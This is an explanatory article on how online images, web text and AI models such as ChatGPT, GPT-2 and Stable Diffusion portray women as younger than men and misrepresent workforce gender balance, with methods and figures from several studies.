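# Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Language Models

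## What is being compared: online content, models and the real population

Age and gender distortion occurs when pictures, text or the output of AI models present women or men as older or younger than they are in the real population. In the United States, working women and men have almost the same median age. Yet in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found that pictures on Google and other large sites, text from across the internet and the chatbot ChatGPT all present women as younger than men.

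A model learns from material that already carries this skew. It could reproduce the skew unchanged or amplify it, or later training could remove it. Researchers disagree about which happens. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because studies use the same words for the results of different comparisons.

### How old US women and men are

The workforce figures come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that publishes the results, reports 2025 employment in five-year age bands. Interpolating within the 40-to-44 band gives a median age of about 41.9 for employed men and 41.7 for employed women. The bureau's official medians, in *Median age of the labor force, by sex, race, and ethnicity* (2024), also count people looking for work. The gap between men and women is tiny and has changed direction.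 In 2023 the official medians were 41.7 for men and 41.4 for women, but women were older by 0.5 years in 2003 and 0.3 years in 2013.

Women are older than men in the US population as a whole. The Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) gives a median age of 40.7 for females and 38.1 for males in 2025. The gap disappears among workers largely because fewer women hold jobs late in life. In 2024, 22.6% of men aged 65 or over were working, compared with 15.7% of women, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics report on employment by age and sex. A set of pictures in which women and men had the same average age would therefore match the workforce but understate women's age relative to men's in the whole population.

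The choice matters just as much for older people of both sexes. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, people aged 50 or over made up about 46% of civilian adults but only about 33% of employed people, with nearly the same share among employed women and men.

The benchmark population is the real group against which researchers check pictures or text. It can be narrower than the whole workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also breaks employment down by sex, age and broad type of job, and the age balance between men and women varies by type. In management, business and financial jobs, about 28% of the men and 24% of the women were 55 or older in 2025. In sales and office jobs, the figures were about 23% of the men and 26% of the women. The agency's *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* table gives median ages for single occupations but does not split them by sex,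 which limits how precisely researchers can check a picture of, say, an accountant.

### Three comparisons

A study of a model's skew can compare the make-up of the benchmark population, the training data and the model's output. Comparing online content with the population shows whether the internet misrepresents people. Comparing the model's output with its training data shows whether the model has added any distortion. Comparing the output with the population shows how far what users see differs from reality, whatever the cause.

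In a hypothetical occupation, women hold 40% of the jobs but appear in 30% of the training images for that occupation and 15% of the images the model generates.

| Comparison | Gap | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training images with workforce | 40 − 30 = 10 points | Distortion in the content |
| Generated images with training images | 30 − 15 = 15 points | Amplification by the model |
| Generated images with workforce | 40 − 15 = 25 points | Distortion in the output |

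Amplification is the 15-point gap in the middle row. The 25-point gap in the bottom row combines the skew already in the training data with the skew the model added, and the 40% and 15% figures alone are not enough to separate the two. If the training images had also shown 15% women, the output would be just as far from the workforce, but the model would have amplified nothing. Output about as skewed as the training data is called reflection, though people also use that word for output that matches the labour market, which is a separate claim. If a correction raised the share of women in the generated images to 55%, it would be an overcorrection, 15 points above the workforce.

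The same subtraction applies to age, with the result in years. The age gap between women and men in the workforce is close to zero, so nearly any age gap between them in pictures of workers counts as distortion.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, use a slightly different formula for amplification, which they take from earlier work:

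$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Here *G* is the percentage of women among the generated images and *T* the percentage among the training images. The formula measures how far each percentage is from an even split and takes the difference. For the invented occupation, this gives 35 − 20 = 15, which matches the table. The formula does not use labour market data. It can also miss a reversal in the skew; for example, a model that turned 30% women into 70% would score zero. Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations whose skew changes direction.

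The harder problem is deciding which training images belong in *T*, because the choice can determine whether a model appears to amplify a bias. In an example from Seshadri and colleagues, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images, which indicates amplification. But among training images whose captions, like the researchers' prompts, do not mention gender, the share is also about 10%, which indicates almost none.

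They could make this calculation because Stable Diffusion, the image generator they studied, was trained on a public collection of captioned pictures. Few commercial chatbots have public training data, so the same calculation is rarely possible for them. Guilbeault and colleagues write that ChatGPT "amplifies" age-related gender bias. They compared the résumés it wrote for women with those it wrote for men and found an age gap that the workforce does not have. This is evidence of distortion, but they did not compare ChatGPT's output with its training data, so how much of the skew the model added is unknown.

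### Reading age and gender off pictures and words

Photographs seldom come with an age attached, so Guilbeault and colleagues had people judge the age and gender of faces in pictures from Google Images and Wikipedia. Software cropped out each face, and three coders judged it. The coders came from a pool of 6,392 people hired through Mechanical Turk, an online job market. The researchers used the majority answer for gender. For age, each coder chose one of seven bands (0–11, 12–17, 18–24, 25–34, 35–54, 55–74, 75 and over), and the researchers numbered the bands from 1 to 7 and averaged the three answers. The results are therefore in fractions of a band, which do not convert neatly into years because the 18–24 band covers seven years and the 35–54 band covers twenty.

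For larger collections, researchers often use a classifier, a program that estimates gender or age from a face. Seshadri and colleagues used the classifier CLIP on both training and generated images, and kept an image only when CLIP gave one gender a probability of at least 0.9. A classifier is fast and consistent, but it was also trained on pictures, so it may have learned some of the associations the researcher wants to measure.

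Coders and classifiers both estimate how old someone *looks*. To measure real ages, Guilbeault and colleagues used existing collections of celebrity photographs. The film database IMDb and Wikipedia list celebrities' dates of birth, and subtracting these from the date of a photograph, where it is known, gives the person's age at the time. This avoids guessing ages from appearance but limits the sample to celebrities. The entertainment industry may employ younger women, and a real age gap among film stars is weak evidence of one among nurses.

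Make-up and photo filters can make a person look younger, which Delecourt gave as a reason for examining text as well as images, according to Dylan Walsh's account of the study for UC Berkeley. The main tool for text is the word embedding, a list of numbers that places a word in a space where words used in similar contexts lie close together. "Nurse", for example, would lie nearer to "hospital" than to "anchor". Researchers usually measure closeness with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings.

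Guilbeault and colleagues measure whether a word leans female or male by taking its average distance from five female words (*woman*, *her*, *she*, *female*, *girl*) and subtracting its average distance from five male counterparts. A positive score means the word is closer to the male words. They build an age scale in the same way, with *child*, *teenager* and *adolescent* at one end and *adult*, *senior* and *elder* at the other. They score 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", on both scales and test whether the categories that lean female also lean young.

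In newer language models, the numbers that represent a word change with the sentence around it. For GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, the researchers therefore replaced the single words with fifty matched sentences for each end of a scale, such as "he is a boy" and "she is a girl".

An embedding score is not measured in years, so subtracting a census median age from it would be meaningless. Guilbeault and colleagues reasonably use the score to measure text on the internet, but because it comes from a trained model, the score alone cannot distinguish a skew in the text from one introduced in training.

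### Pretraining and post-training

Chatbots learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. Post-training then teaches it to act as an assistant, using instructions, example answers and human or written preferences.

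*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) follows models through three steps of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it receives a reward when a program confirms its answer, for example to a mathematical problem. Comparing the model with the base model after each step shows where the skew changes. The study looks at two behaviours, which may not improve together: how a model writes about a person whose gender the prompt states, and which gender it supplies when the prompt states none.

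The two training stages complicate the middle row of the table because "training data" might mean only the web text, or it might also include the example answers and preferences used afterwards, which can have a different skew or none. If a finished chatbot shows less skew than the internet, pretraining may have reproduced the internet's skew and post-training may have reduced it. Comparing the chatbot with web text measures only the combined effect of the two stages.

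### Paired audits

Much of the evidence on hiring comes from another kind of test, the paired audit. Researchers give a decision-maker applications that are identical except for one detail, usually a name that signals gender or race, and compare the responses. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

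In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had language models act as hiring managers. They built matched applicants for each of about 6,000 real US job postings and had the model answer only yes or no to offering each applicant a phone interview. The gender gap is the percentage of yes answers for male names minus the percentage for female names. Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer cancel out, so the whole gap comes from pairs in which only one applicant gets a yes.

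The benchmark in such an audit is equal treatment, so the difference between how men and women are treated should be zero, regardless of how many women hold the job or appear in the training data. A model could therefore pass a paired audit and still draw nine male engineers out of ten. A test of gender alone also doesn't detect gendered ageism, which is prejudice that depends on age and gender together, such as treating older women worse than older men. Detecting it requires an audit that varies both, with an older and a younger version of each applicant under a man's name and a woman's. Gao and colleagues keep age constant within each pair.

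### Three views of what models do

Guilbeault and colleagues argue that widely used algorithms, including ChatGPT, amplify the association between women and youth that they inherit and could spread it further. Others hold that models mostly reflect bias already present in their data or in the labour market. *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a report from Spain's Science Media Centre (SMC España) on a study of AI in recruitment, describes the models' biases as reflecting the labour market's structural inequalities. Gao and colleagues argue instead that later training has reversed parts of the bias, so that newer models tend to favour women where an older one favoured men. They regard the reversed gap as unequal treatment too.

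## The case that online images and text distort age and gender

Before 2025, most research on how age and gender combine came from small surveys, interviews with professional women and studies of single industries such as film and sport. The results conflicted. Some studies found that employers passed over older women for jobs and promotions, while some recent surveys found no sign of this in the organisations they covered and even suggested that stereotypes affect older women less than older men. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that such small studies can miss a bias that is visible only across a whole culture. Guilbeault told Reese (2025), who wrote about their study for Stanford's business school, that the aim was to "characterize a culture-wide trend".

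Age suits that aim because it has a true value. Psychologists disagree about whether widespread stereotypes are accurate or exaggerated, and for some traits, such as intelligence, they also disagree about how to measure the trait. Age is much less open to dispute because it can be calculated from a date of birth. According to Walsh, Delecourt calls age-related gender bias a "culture-wide, statistical distortion of reality".

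The case is strong mainly because the evidence is varied, so an objection to one result does not explain the others. The age gap between women and men appears in photographs where people guessed the ages, but also among celebrities whose dates of birth are public, so bad guesses alone cannot explain it. It also appears in pictures of doctors and neighbours, so it is not limited to celebrities. Text links women with youth as well, which make-up and filters cannot explain.

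### Age in pictures and videos

The largest part of the image study uses the 3,495 categories of people in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. In August 2020, the researchers searched Google Images for each category and saved the top 100 results. They ran the searches from ten servers in New York City, using new Google accounts with no history that Google could use to tailor the results. For the 2,960 categories whose names don't specify a gender, they also searched with "female" and "male" in front, as in "female doctor".

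Three coders then judged each face. The researchers discarded the images in which coders found no human face, about 18% of the total. They also threw out the answers of the 15% of coders who could not pick the opposite of "down" from a list of four words, and had other people judge those faces. This left 657,035 images from Google. The researchers put a smaller set from Wikipedia through the same steps, then added collections that other teams had built, some with real ages and some with ages estimated by software.

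| Collection | Images (rounded) | Source of the ages | How much younger the women are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, plain searches | 161,500 | Coders | 0.37 of a band |
| Google, searches naming a gender | 495,600 | Coders | 0.29 of a band |
| Wikipedia | 14,700 | Coders | 0.71 of a band |
| IMDb, celebrities | 451,600 | Dates of birth | 6.5 years |
| Wikipedia, celebrities | 58,000 | Dates of birth | 3.27 years |
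| Google, celebrities | 149,900 | Dates of birth | 5.35 years |
| UTK, faces from across the web | 24,100 | Software | 5.12 years |
| Adience, photographs from Flickr | 17,500 | Software | 0.18 of a band, on its own eight-band scale |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, online news | 13,100 | Software | 0.84 of a step, on a scale from "baby" to "senior" |
| YouTube Faces, celebrities | 3,600 | Software | 0.87 of a step, on the same scale |

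The women are younger in every row, but the sizes of the gaps are harder to compare because the collections use different age scales. A gap of 0.37 of a band would result if 37 of every 100 women were one band younger than the men, say 25–34 instead of 35–54, and the other 63 matched them. That difference would be visible in a page of search results, but the ages of the women and men would still largely overlap.

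The mix of jobs in which women and men appear explains little of the age gap between them. The mix would matter if women turned up mostly in results for jobs that young people do, and men in results for jobs that older people do. But searches that name a gender, such as "female doctor" and "male doctor", return women and men in the same job, and across the 2,960 categories the women were still 0.29 of a band younger.

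Guilbeault and colleagues also repeated the Google searches from cities in other countries and found the same pattern. The gap remained when they accounted for the coders' own age, gender and politics, how common or ambiguous the category's name was, and whether the picture was a photograph or a drawn avatar. In a separate test, coders judged faces whose true ages the researchers knew, and they were accurate, equally so for both genders.

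The searches were run in August 2020, and Google has had more than six years since then to change its results, so the 0.37 may no longer hold. But the searches predate the popular AI image generators, so people must have made and chosen nearly all of these pictures. The gap therefore existed before any skew those generators have added.

#### Celebrities of known age

The IMDb and Wikipedia pictures come from an existing collection that covers the 100,000 most visited pages on IMDb. The celebrity pictures from Google come from another collection, whose creators searched for each name with a year, from "Emma Watson 2004" to "Emma Watson 2013", and so knew roughly when each photograph was taken. In all three sets, the most common age for women is in the twenties. For men, it is 40 on IMDb and 50 on Google.

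The rows for IMDb and Wikipedia cover the same group of celebrities, but the gap on IMDb is twice as large. This suggests that the gap also depends on which pictures a site carries, how many it has of each person, and when in their careers the pictures were taken. If the only cause were that the film industry makes young women and older men famous, the gap should be about the same on both sites.

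Guilbeault and colleagues attribute the celebrity gap partly to the entertainment industry's hiring, its treatment of women as objects and its ideas about status.

#### Collections for training software, and videos

Computer scientists built the UTK, Adience and Labeled Faces in the Wild collections to train and test face recognition programs, so those programs learn from images in which the women are younger. Software estimated the ages, with some checking by people, so these rows are weaker evidence about true ages than the celebrity rows. They are better evidence about what programs learn from, because a program trained on one of these collections gets the estimated ages along with the faces.

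To study video, Guilbeault and colleagues used two collections of stills from YouTube. In YouTube Faces, from 2011, women appeared younger than men by 0.87 of a step. CelebV-HQ, from 2022, has 35,666 images from the top ten YouTube videos for each celebrity on a list. It labels each face only as young or not young, and 33% of the women are labeled young, compared with 20% of the men.

The video evidence is thin. Both collections consist of celebrities, and YouTube Faces shows the same people as Labeled Faces in the Wild, so the near-identical gaps of 0.84 and 0.87 are closer to one finding than two. Neither collection includes the ordinary people filming themselves who make up so much of YouTube and similar sites. The researchers write that a full study of online video was beyond their scope.

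### Occupational status and pay

Guilbeault and colleagues also argue that the age gap is largest where it could do the most harm, in pictures of well-paid and prestigious work. They recruited 1,002 Americans through the survey site Prolific, and each rated the status and prestige of 20 occupations from a list of 867. The researchers then tested whether Google images of higher-rated occupations also tended to show men as older than women.

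The age gap in pictures was only slightly larger in occupations with higher status and earnings. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship, its correlation was 0.08 with perceived status, 0.11 with an existing index of occupational prestige, and 0.11 with median earnings. Its correlation with the pay gap, meaning how much more men earn than women in the same occupation, was 0.04.

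Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. That share is about 1.2% for earnings and less than 0.2% for the pay gap. Knowing only an occupation's pay would hardly help someone guess whether its pictures show older men and younger women.

The paper also reports that these correlations are highly statistically significant, which means only that they are unlikely to be exactly zero. With enough data, even a tiny correlation passes such a test, and the pay calculations use 4,444 data points because they count the same occupations again for each year from 2015 to 2022. The comparison with the prestige index counts each of 532 occupations once, and its result is much less significant. It would arise by chance about 1 time in 100 if there were no relationship.

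The direction is consistent across all four measures, and the researchers report that it survives a range of statistical controls. This supports the claim that prestigious, well-paid jobs lean slightly further towards older men. It does not show a large age gap in high-status jobs and none in low-status ones, as readers are likely to assume.

### Age and gender in text

With images, researchers can compare the women in the results for "doctor" with the men in the same results. A sentence about a doctor may give neither age nor gender, so for text Guilbeault and colleagues compare whole categories with one another, placing each on the female–male and young–old scales described earlier.

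Each category *c* receives two scores:

$$g(c) = \bar{d}(c, F) - \bar{d}(c, M) \qquad a(c) = \bar{d}(c, Y) - \bar{d}(c, O)$$

Here *F*, *M*, *Y* and *O* are the sets of female, male, young and old words (or, for GPT-2, sentences), and the *d* with a bar is the category's average distance from everything in a set.

Some invented distances show how this works. Suppose "secretary" lies 0.50 from the female words and 0.62 from the male ones, and 0.60 from the young words and 0.66 from the old ones. Its scores are then −0.12 for gender and −0.06 for age, so it leans female and young. Suppose "chairman" lies 0.70 from the female words, 0.55 from the male, 0.75 from the young and 0.62 from the old. Its scores are 0.15 and 0.13, which makes it male and old. The researchers do this for all 3,495 categories, stretch each set of scores to run from 0 to 1, and calculate the correlation between the two.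 (The stretching makes a chart easier to read and leaves the correlation unchanged.)

The correlation in GPT-2 Large was 0.87, which accounts for about 76% of the variation (0.87 squared), compared with roughly 1% for occupational pay and the age gap in pictures. Categories such as "intern", "secretary" and "novice" were at the young and female end, while "chairman of the board", "chief of staff" and "military personnel" were at the old and male end.

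GPT-2's training text comes mostly from Reddit and the pages that Reddit users linked to, which cover only part of the internet. So the researchers repeated the test in eight other models, including Word2Vec, GloVe, BERT and GPT-4, whose training texts date from between 2013 and 2023 and include news, Wikipedia and Twitter. The pattern appeared in all eight, and it held when the researchers controlled for how common each word is and how many meanings it has.

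The word "senior", which the researchers use to mark the old end of the scale, describes rank as well as age. "Chairman of the board" may lie close to it because chairmen hold high rank, not because they are old. The scale would then mix a stereotype about age with one about power. The researchers repeated the test with longer lists whose old end included "elderly", "retired" and "aged", and got the same result. This partly addresses the problem, since those words have little to do with rank. But the longer list still contained "senior", so rank may account for some of the 0.87.

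The text result also differs in meaning from the picture result. It is a correlation across categories, so it shows that the kinds of people writers associate with women are also the kinds they associate with youth. It doesn't show that texts describe female doctors as younger than male doctors. The association still conflicts with the facts, since US occupations with more women don't have younger workers. When the researchers had ChatGPT write résumés, it did make women younger than men in the same occupation.

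It is unclear why text links women with youth. Everyday speech may be part of the reason. Colleagues in universities and companies are more likely to call women "girls" than to use a comparable word for men, which would bring words for women closer to words for the young. Guilbeault and colleagues also note that most Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are men, and suggest, without testing the idea, that this may shape what the text contains.

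### Men as the default person

How often women appear is a separate question from how old they look. Earlier research on gender alone found that online text and pictures present men as the default.

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested an old claim from philosophy and linguistics that speakers treat a man as a person and a woman as a special kind of person. Writers use "he" more often than "she" in news and books, but this may only reflect the convention of using "he" for someone whose gender is unknown, so word counts can't settle the question. The researchers instead compared the contexts in which words appear, using word embeddings from the May 2017 edition of the Common Crawl, a collection of nearly 3 billion web pages containing more than 630 billion words, mostly English. They measured whether 30 words for people,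 such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", were closer to 36 words for men or to 38 words for women.

The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The difference in similarity was small, at 0.017 on a scale where "scientist" and "researcher" score 0.767 and "scientist" and "smart" score 0.204. But scores vary little from word to word, so the difference is nearly half a standard deviation (0.465), which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. Other researchers, using a similar method on text, had found a link between science and men and between the arts and women that is more than twice as strong, at 1.24.

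If "person" is closer to words for men than to words for women, words for people's traits and actions should be too. Bailey and colleagues tested 538 words for character traits, such as "extroverted", a separate list of 178 traits from research on gender stereotypes, and 252 verbs, such as "love" and "annoy". All three sets were closer to the words for men, though the effects were smaller, at 0.19 to 0.29 of a standard deviation.

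They also found that web text associates gender with personality traits asymmetrically. Words for women lay closer to traits that people consider feminine, such as compassionate, than to traits they consider masculine, such as brave. Words for men lay about equally close to both.

The result stayed the same after the researchers removed "he" and other masculine words that can refer to anyone, so that grammatical convention doesn't explain it. Word frequency doesn't either, because words for men were not significantly more common than words for women in the Common Crawl. The pattern also appeared with a different method of building embeddings and in a collection of medical research and clinical notes. Men probably wrote a larger share of the medical text than of the web as a whole, yet the bias was about the same size in both. Bailey and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that male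 authors alone produce the bias, though nobody counted how many authors were men.

#### Pictures against text

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) used the Google images from August 2020 before anyone had analysed them for age. They asked whether images are more skewed by gender than text. They had reason to expect this, because a writer can say that the doctor administered the test without mentioning the doctor's gender, while a photograph of the doctor has to show a particular person.

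The researchers scored each category's faces from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), with 0 for an even split. All three coders agreed on the gender in 91% of the images. For text, the researchers used embeddings from more than 100 billion words of Google News, which covered 2,986 of the categories. They scaled the text scores so that −1 was the most female category and 1 the most male.

The two sets of scores broadly agreed on which categories are male and which female, with a correlation of 0.5, but the pictures were more extreme in both directions. Nurses were more female in pictures than in text, and plumbers were more male. Pictures also leaned further towards men overall, with an average score of 0.14 against 0.03 for text, and 62% of categories leaned male in pictures against 56% in text. "According to the Internet, most people are men", Guilbeault told Fox (2024), in *Online images are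 making gender bias worse, research shows*.

The share of men in a set of pictures is (1 + score) / 2, so the score of 0.14 for all categories means 57% men. The researchers could match 685 occupations to official employment figures from 2019, which gave an average score of 0.08, or 54% men. Pictures of those occupations scored 0.15, or 57.5% men, so they overstated men's actual share by about 3.5 percentage points.

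That is a modest exaggeration on average, but the errors in some occupations are larger. The average also counts every occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it.

The text score for the 685 occupations was 0, and Guilbeault and colleagues describe text as neutral. That description needs more caution than the headcount, because zero on the text scale is the midpoint between the most female category and the most male one, and doesn't necessarily mean that women and men appear equally often. The researchers still found pictures more biased than text when they scaled the scores in other ways, so that ranking looks sound. The claim that text is neutral is less secure and seems to conflict with Bailey's finding, but both can be true, since a list of job titles may balance out even if the plain word "person" leans male.

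They also asked 2,500 people which gender they expected in each category. Pictures were 0.025 more male than people expected and text was 0.084 less male, so the pictures were closer to what people already believe.

The pictures came most often from personal blogs, followed by businesses, news sites and sellers of stock photographs. Guilbeault and colleagues suspect that both bloggers and picture editors favour familiar examples of a type, so someone who needs a picture of an engineer picks the one that looks most like an engineer. If they are right, many people's ordinary choices could make pictures more lopsided than the workforce without anyone intending it.

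#### Women in the news

News is one source of both the pictures and the text, and its imbalance is far larger. Every five years the Global Media Monitoring Project, a network of researchers and women's organisations, codes one day's news around the world. Its *Who Makes the News?* (2025) covers 58,563 people in 30,049 news items from 94 countries on 6 May 2025. Women made up 26% of the people in newspapers and on radio and television, and 29% on news websites.

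The share was about 40% in North America and 19% in both Asia and the Middle East, according to the Global Media Monitoring Project's *GMMP 2025 Key Findings*. In print and broadcast news as a whole, it has risen by nine percentage points since 1995, but by only two since 2010. The charity WACC coordinates the project, and in its account, *GMMP 2025*, Sarah Macharia, who convenes the project's expert group, says that progress has "flatlined".

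The choice of a new pope was the biggest story in many countries on 6 May 2025, and every candidate and voter was a man, but this can't account for much of women's low share of the people in the news that day. Their share was about 24% in 2010, when there was no papal election to lower it. It is harder to say how far 26% is a distortion. Most heads of government and chief executives are men, so accurate reports of what they do will contain mostly men. The news includes half as many women as one would expect from their share of the population, but the shortfall may be far smaller when compared with their share of the people who hold power.

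### Older people missing from view

The monitoring project also records age, and its television figures show age and gender bias combined. In 2010, women and men were close to balance among television presenters in every age group. By 2015, according to UN Women's *Progress for women in news media grinds to a halt* (2015), younger women were heavily over-represented as presenters, but women were only 29% of presenters aged 50 to 64 and none of those aged 65 or over. The drop from near balance to zero in the oldest group is suspiciously large. One day's television includes few presenters of that age, so a handful of people can change the result. The 29% figure for presenters aged 50 to 64 is probably more reliable.

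The 2025 edition found that journalists still tend to describe women by their age and looks. Relatively few of the people in the news are women, but for the past two decades newspapers have been more likely to print photographs of them than of the men, by seven to nine percentage points.

Older men are underrepresented too, though less than older women. The main evidence comes from AARP, a US organisation that campaigns for people over 50. *Media Image Landscape* (Thayer and Skufca, 2020) examined a random sample of 1,116 pictures, drawn from 2.7 million that brands and prominent commentators had posted in 2018 on news sites, blogs, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. All of the accounts had at least a million followers. AARP reports that 15% of the pictures showing adults included someone aged 50 or over, although people of that age made up 46% of US adults.

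The true shortfall is probably larger than those two figures suggest. A picture of five colleagues counts towards the 15% even if only one is over 50. If ages in pictures matched the population, well over 46% of group photographs would include an older person. Even compared with the workforce, where people over 50 hold about a third of the jobs, 15% would be less than half the expected share.

The researchers used software to find pictures only on topics such as finance, travel, medicine and technology, which they chose because they expected older people to be over-represented or under-represented in them. The 15% is therefore an estimate for those topics on very popular accounts, and it may not hold for family photographs or for accounts with 200 followers. AARP also has an interest in the result, because it wants advertisers to show more of the people it represents.

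Seven in ten of the pictures that did include older people showed them in what AARP calls isolated situations, often seated, alone or with a partner, or receiving care. Only 13% showed them at work, compared with 55% of the pictures of younger adults. Some difference is realistic, because many people over 50 have retired. By the employment figures given earlier, someone aged 50 or over is a little under 60% as likely as a younger adult to have a job, but older people in the pictures were less than a quarter as likely to be shown working.

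AARP repeated the exercise with 1,034 images and 500 short videos from 2023, taken from accounts with at least two million followers. It reported that the share of pictures portraying older people negatively had fallen from 28% to 10%, while the share showing them with a phone, computer or similar device had risen from 4% to 33%. The share showing them at work rose only from 13% to 14%. The new sample cannot be used to tell whether older people appeared more often than the earlier 15%, because, as AARP describes it, every picture featured someone aged 50 or over.

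## The case that models add to the distortion

Guilbeault and colleagues argue that ChatGPT amplifies the skew in the material it was trained on, and newer studies have found text and image models whose output is far more lopsided than the workforce. Almost none of this research compares the output with the training data, so the models might be reproducing the skew without amplifying it. Amplification remains an inference that some results support better than others.

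### Résumés written and scored by ChatGPT

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write résumés for 54 occupations, including astronaut, bookkeeper and social worker. Each request asked for a date of birth, a graduation date, the total years of relevant experience and a list of skills. In the main test, the request also gave the applicant one of 16 female or 16 male names, which an earlier audit had matched for popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and perceived age. Without the match on age, a gap between the women's and men's résumés could arise because some of the female names were more common among younger people. The researchers made 20 requests for each pairing of name and occupation, which produced 34,560 résumés.

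For the same occupation, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. Female names made applicants younger and less experienced than those in 2,700 résumés generated without a name or gender, while male names made them older and more experienced. When ChatGPT chose the name and gender itself, the men were still 1.3 years older.

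Working women and men have almost the same median age, so the 1.6-year gap in ChatGPT's résumés is a distortion, though a modest one. Women were more than five years younger than men in Google's celebrity pictures and in the UTK collection of faces. Résumés and photographs differ too much for this comparison to show that ChatGPT weakened the skew, but the 1.6-year gap does not by itself suggest that the model strengthened it.

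The researchers then gave each résumé back to ChatGPT with the job title and asked for a score from 1 to 100. Scores rose with the applicant's age (correlation 0.27). After the researchers accounted for occupation and name, each extra year of age added about 0.04 of a point, so a 60-year-old would score roughly 1.2 points more than a 30-year-old. The rise was about 0.04 of a point a year steeper for men than for women, and older men received the highest scores. Among young applicants, however, women outscored men. Gao and colleagues also found in their hiring audits that newer models favoured women.

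Differences of about a point are small, though they could decide the order when an employer ranks many similar résumés. Their cause is less clear, because ChatGPT had written the résumés it scored, and they differed in more than age and gender. It had given men more experience than women, and older applicants would normally have more than younger ones. The main regressions control for occupation and name but not experience, so an older man's higher score may partly reflect the longer career on his résumé.

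A real applicant would also supply her own dates, so the invented ages are better evidence of what the model associates with a woman's name than of direct harm to job seekers. The test is weak evidence about current chatbots, because it is two and a half years old and OpenAI has since released much more capable models.

### One gender for every profile

*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test that used a different method. Four language models wrote more than 1.5 million profiles of imaginary US workers in 41 occupations. The models were GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 from China and Mistral-medium from France. Each request named an occupation and asked for details including a name, age, gender, ethnicity and salary. The researchers made every request in a new conversation so that a model could not balance one profile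 against the last. They compared the results with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2023. Their main analyses cover gender and race, not age.

In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every profile they wrote the same gender, while the more common gender made up 99% of GPT-4's profiles and 89% of Gemini's.

The researchers also measured variety with Shannon entropy. If *p* is the share of women in an occupation, its entropy is

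$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 when women and men appear equally often and 0 when everyone has the same gender. It averaged 0.66 in the real workforce, which is the value for an occupation split 83 to 17. The averages for the models were 0.45 for Gemini (a split of about 91 to 9), 0.30 for GPT-4 (about 95 to 5) and 0.15 for Mistral (about 98 to 2).

This is better evidence of amplification than the résumé test, even though van der Linden and colleagues compared the profiles only with the workforce. Text about almost any occupation mentions some workers of each gender. A model that gives every profile the same gender is therefore almost certainly more skewed than the text it learned from, whatever the exact proportions in that text. The form of the request may encourage this. A person asked for one example of a construction worker might reasonably describe a man, and might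 do so every time. Each answer would be sensible, but thousands of them together would misrepresent the occupation. (Why models settle on one answer in this way is a separate question.)

The majority gender in a model's profiles for an occupation is not always the stereotypical one. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, it was the opposite of the majority in the workforce, and 20 of those reversals were towards women. Women are 23% of US chefs, but they were 59% to 100% of the chefs in the four models' profiles. Gemini, which had the most reversals, made 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers women, although the real figures are 20% and 15%. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute such results to efforts to make the models' output more diverse. If they are right, the reversals are overcorrections and show that a model can add distortion in either direction.

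It is harder to tell whether the models show too many women overall. On average across occupations, the models slightly overrepresent women. But a regression that pools all the models estimates that they show 6.1 percentage points too few women in an occupation where the real share is 36%, the median. Separate regressions find too many women for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and too few only for Gemini, so the pooled estimate is not very reliable. The lack of variety within occupations is a more reliable result, because it appears in all four models.

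The models understated the pay gap between men and women. Men earned more than women by a median of $7,592 in the occupations that the researchers could compare, but three of the four models typically gave women and men identical salaries.

### Pictures of workers

Image generators can also misrepresent the gender balance of the workforce without exaggerating its stereotypes. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion. They chose ten occupations that they class as historically male and ten that they class as historically female, and used five gender-neutral prompts for each, such as "a photo of a [job]". They used the DeepFace classifier to label the gender of the person in each picture, then subtracted women's share of the US workforce from their share of the pictures. They call the difference an "amplification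 gap", though it measures distortion in either direction.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Women in the pictures | Gap from workforce, all 20 occupations | Gap from workforce, historically female occupations | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23.0% | −27.1 points | −41.1 points | 28.9 points |
| 2.1 | 22.7% | −27.6 points | −39.8 points | 31.5 points |
| XL | 19.0% | −31.2 points | −45.9 points | 32.5 points |
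| 3 Medium | 29.9% | −20.4 points | −26.0 points | 29.1 points |

Women hold about half the jobs on average across these 20 occupations but made up only 24% of the people in the pictures. The newest version matched the workforce most closely, but the widely used XL version was further from it than the versions before and after it.

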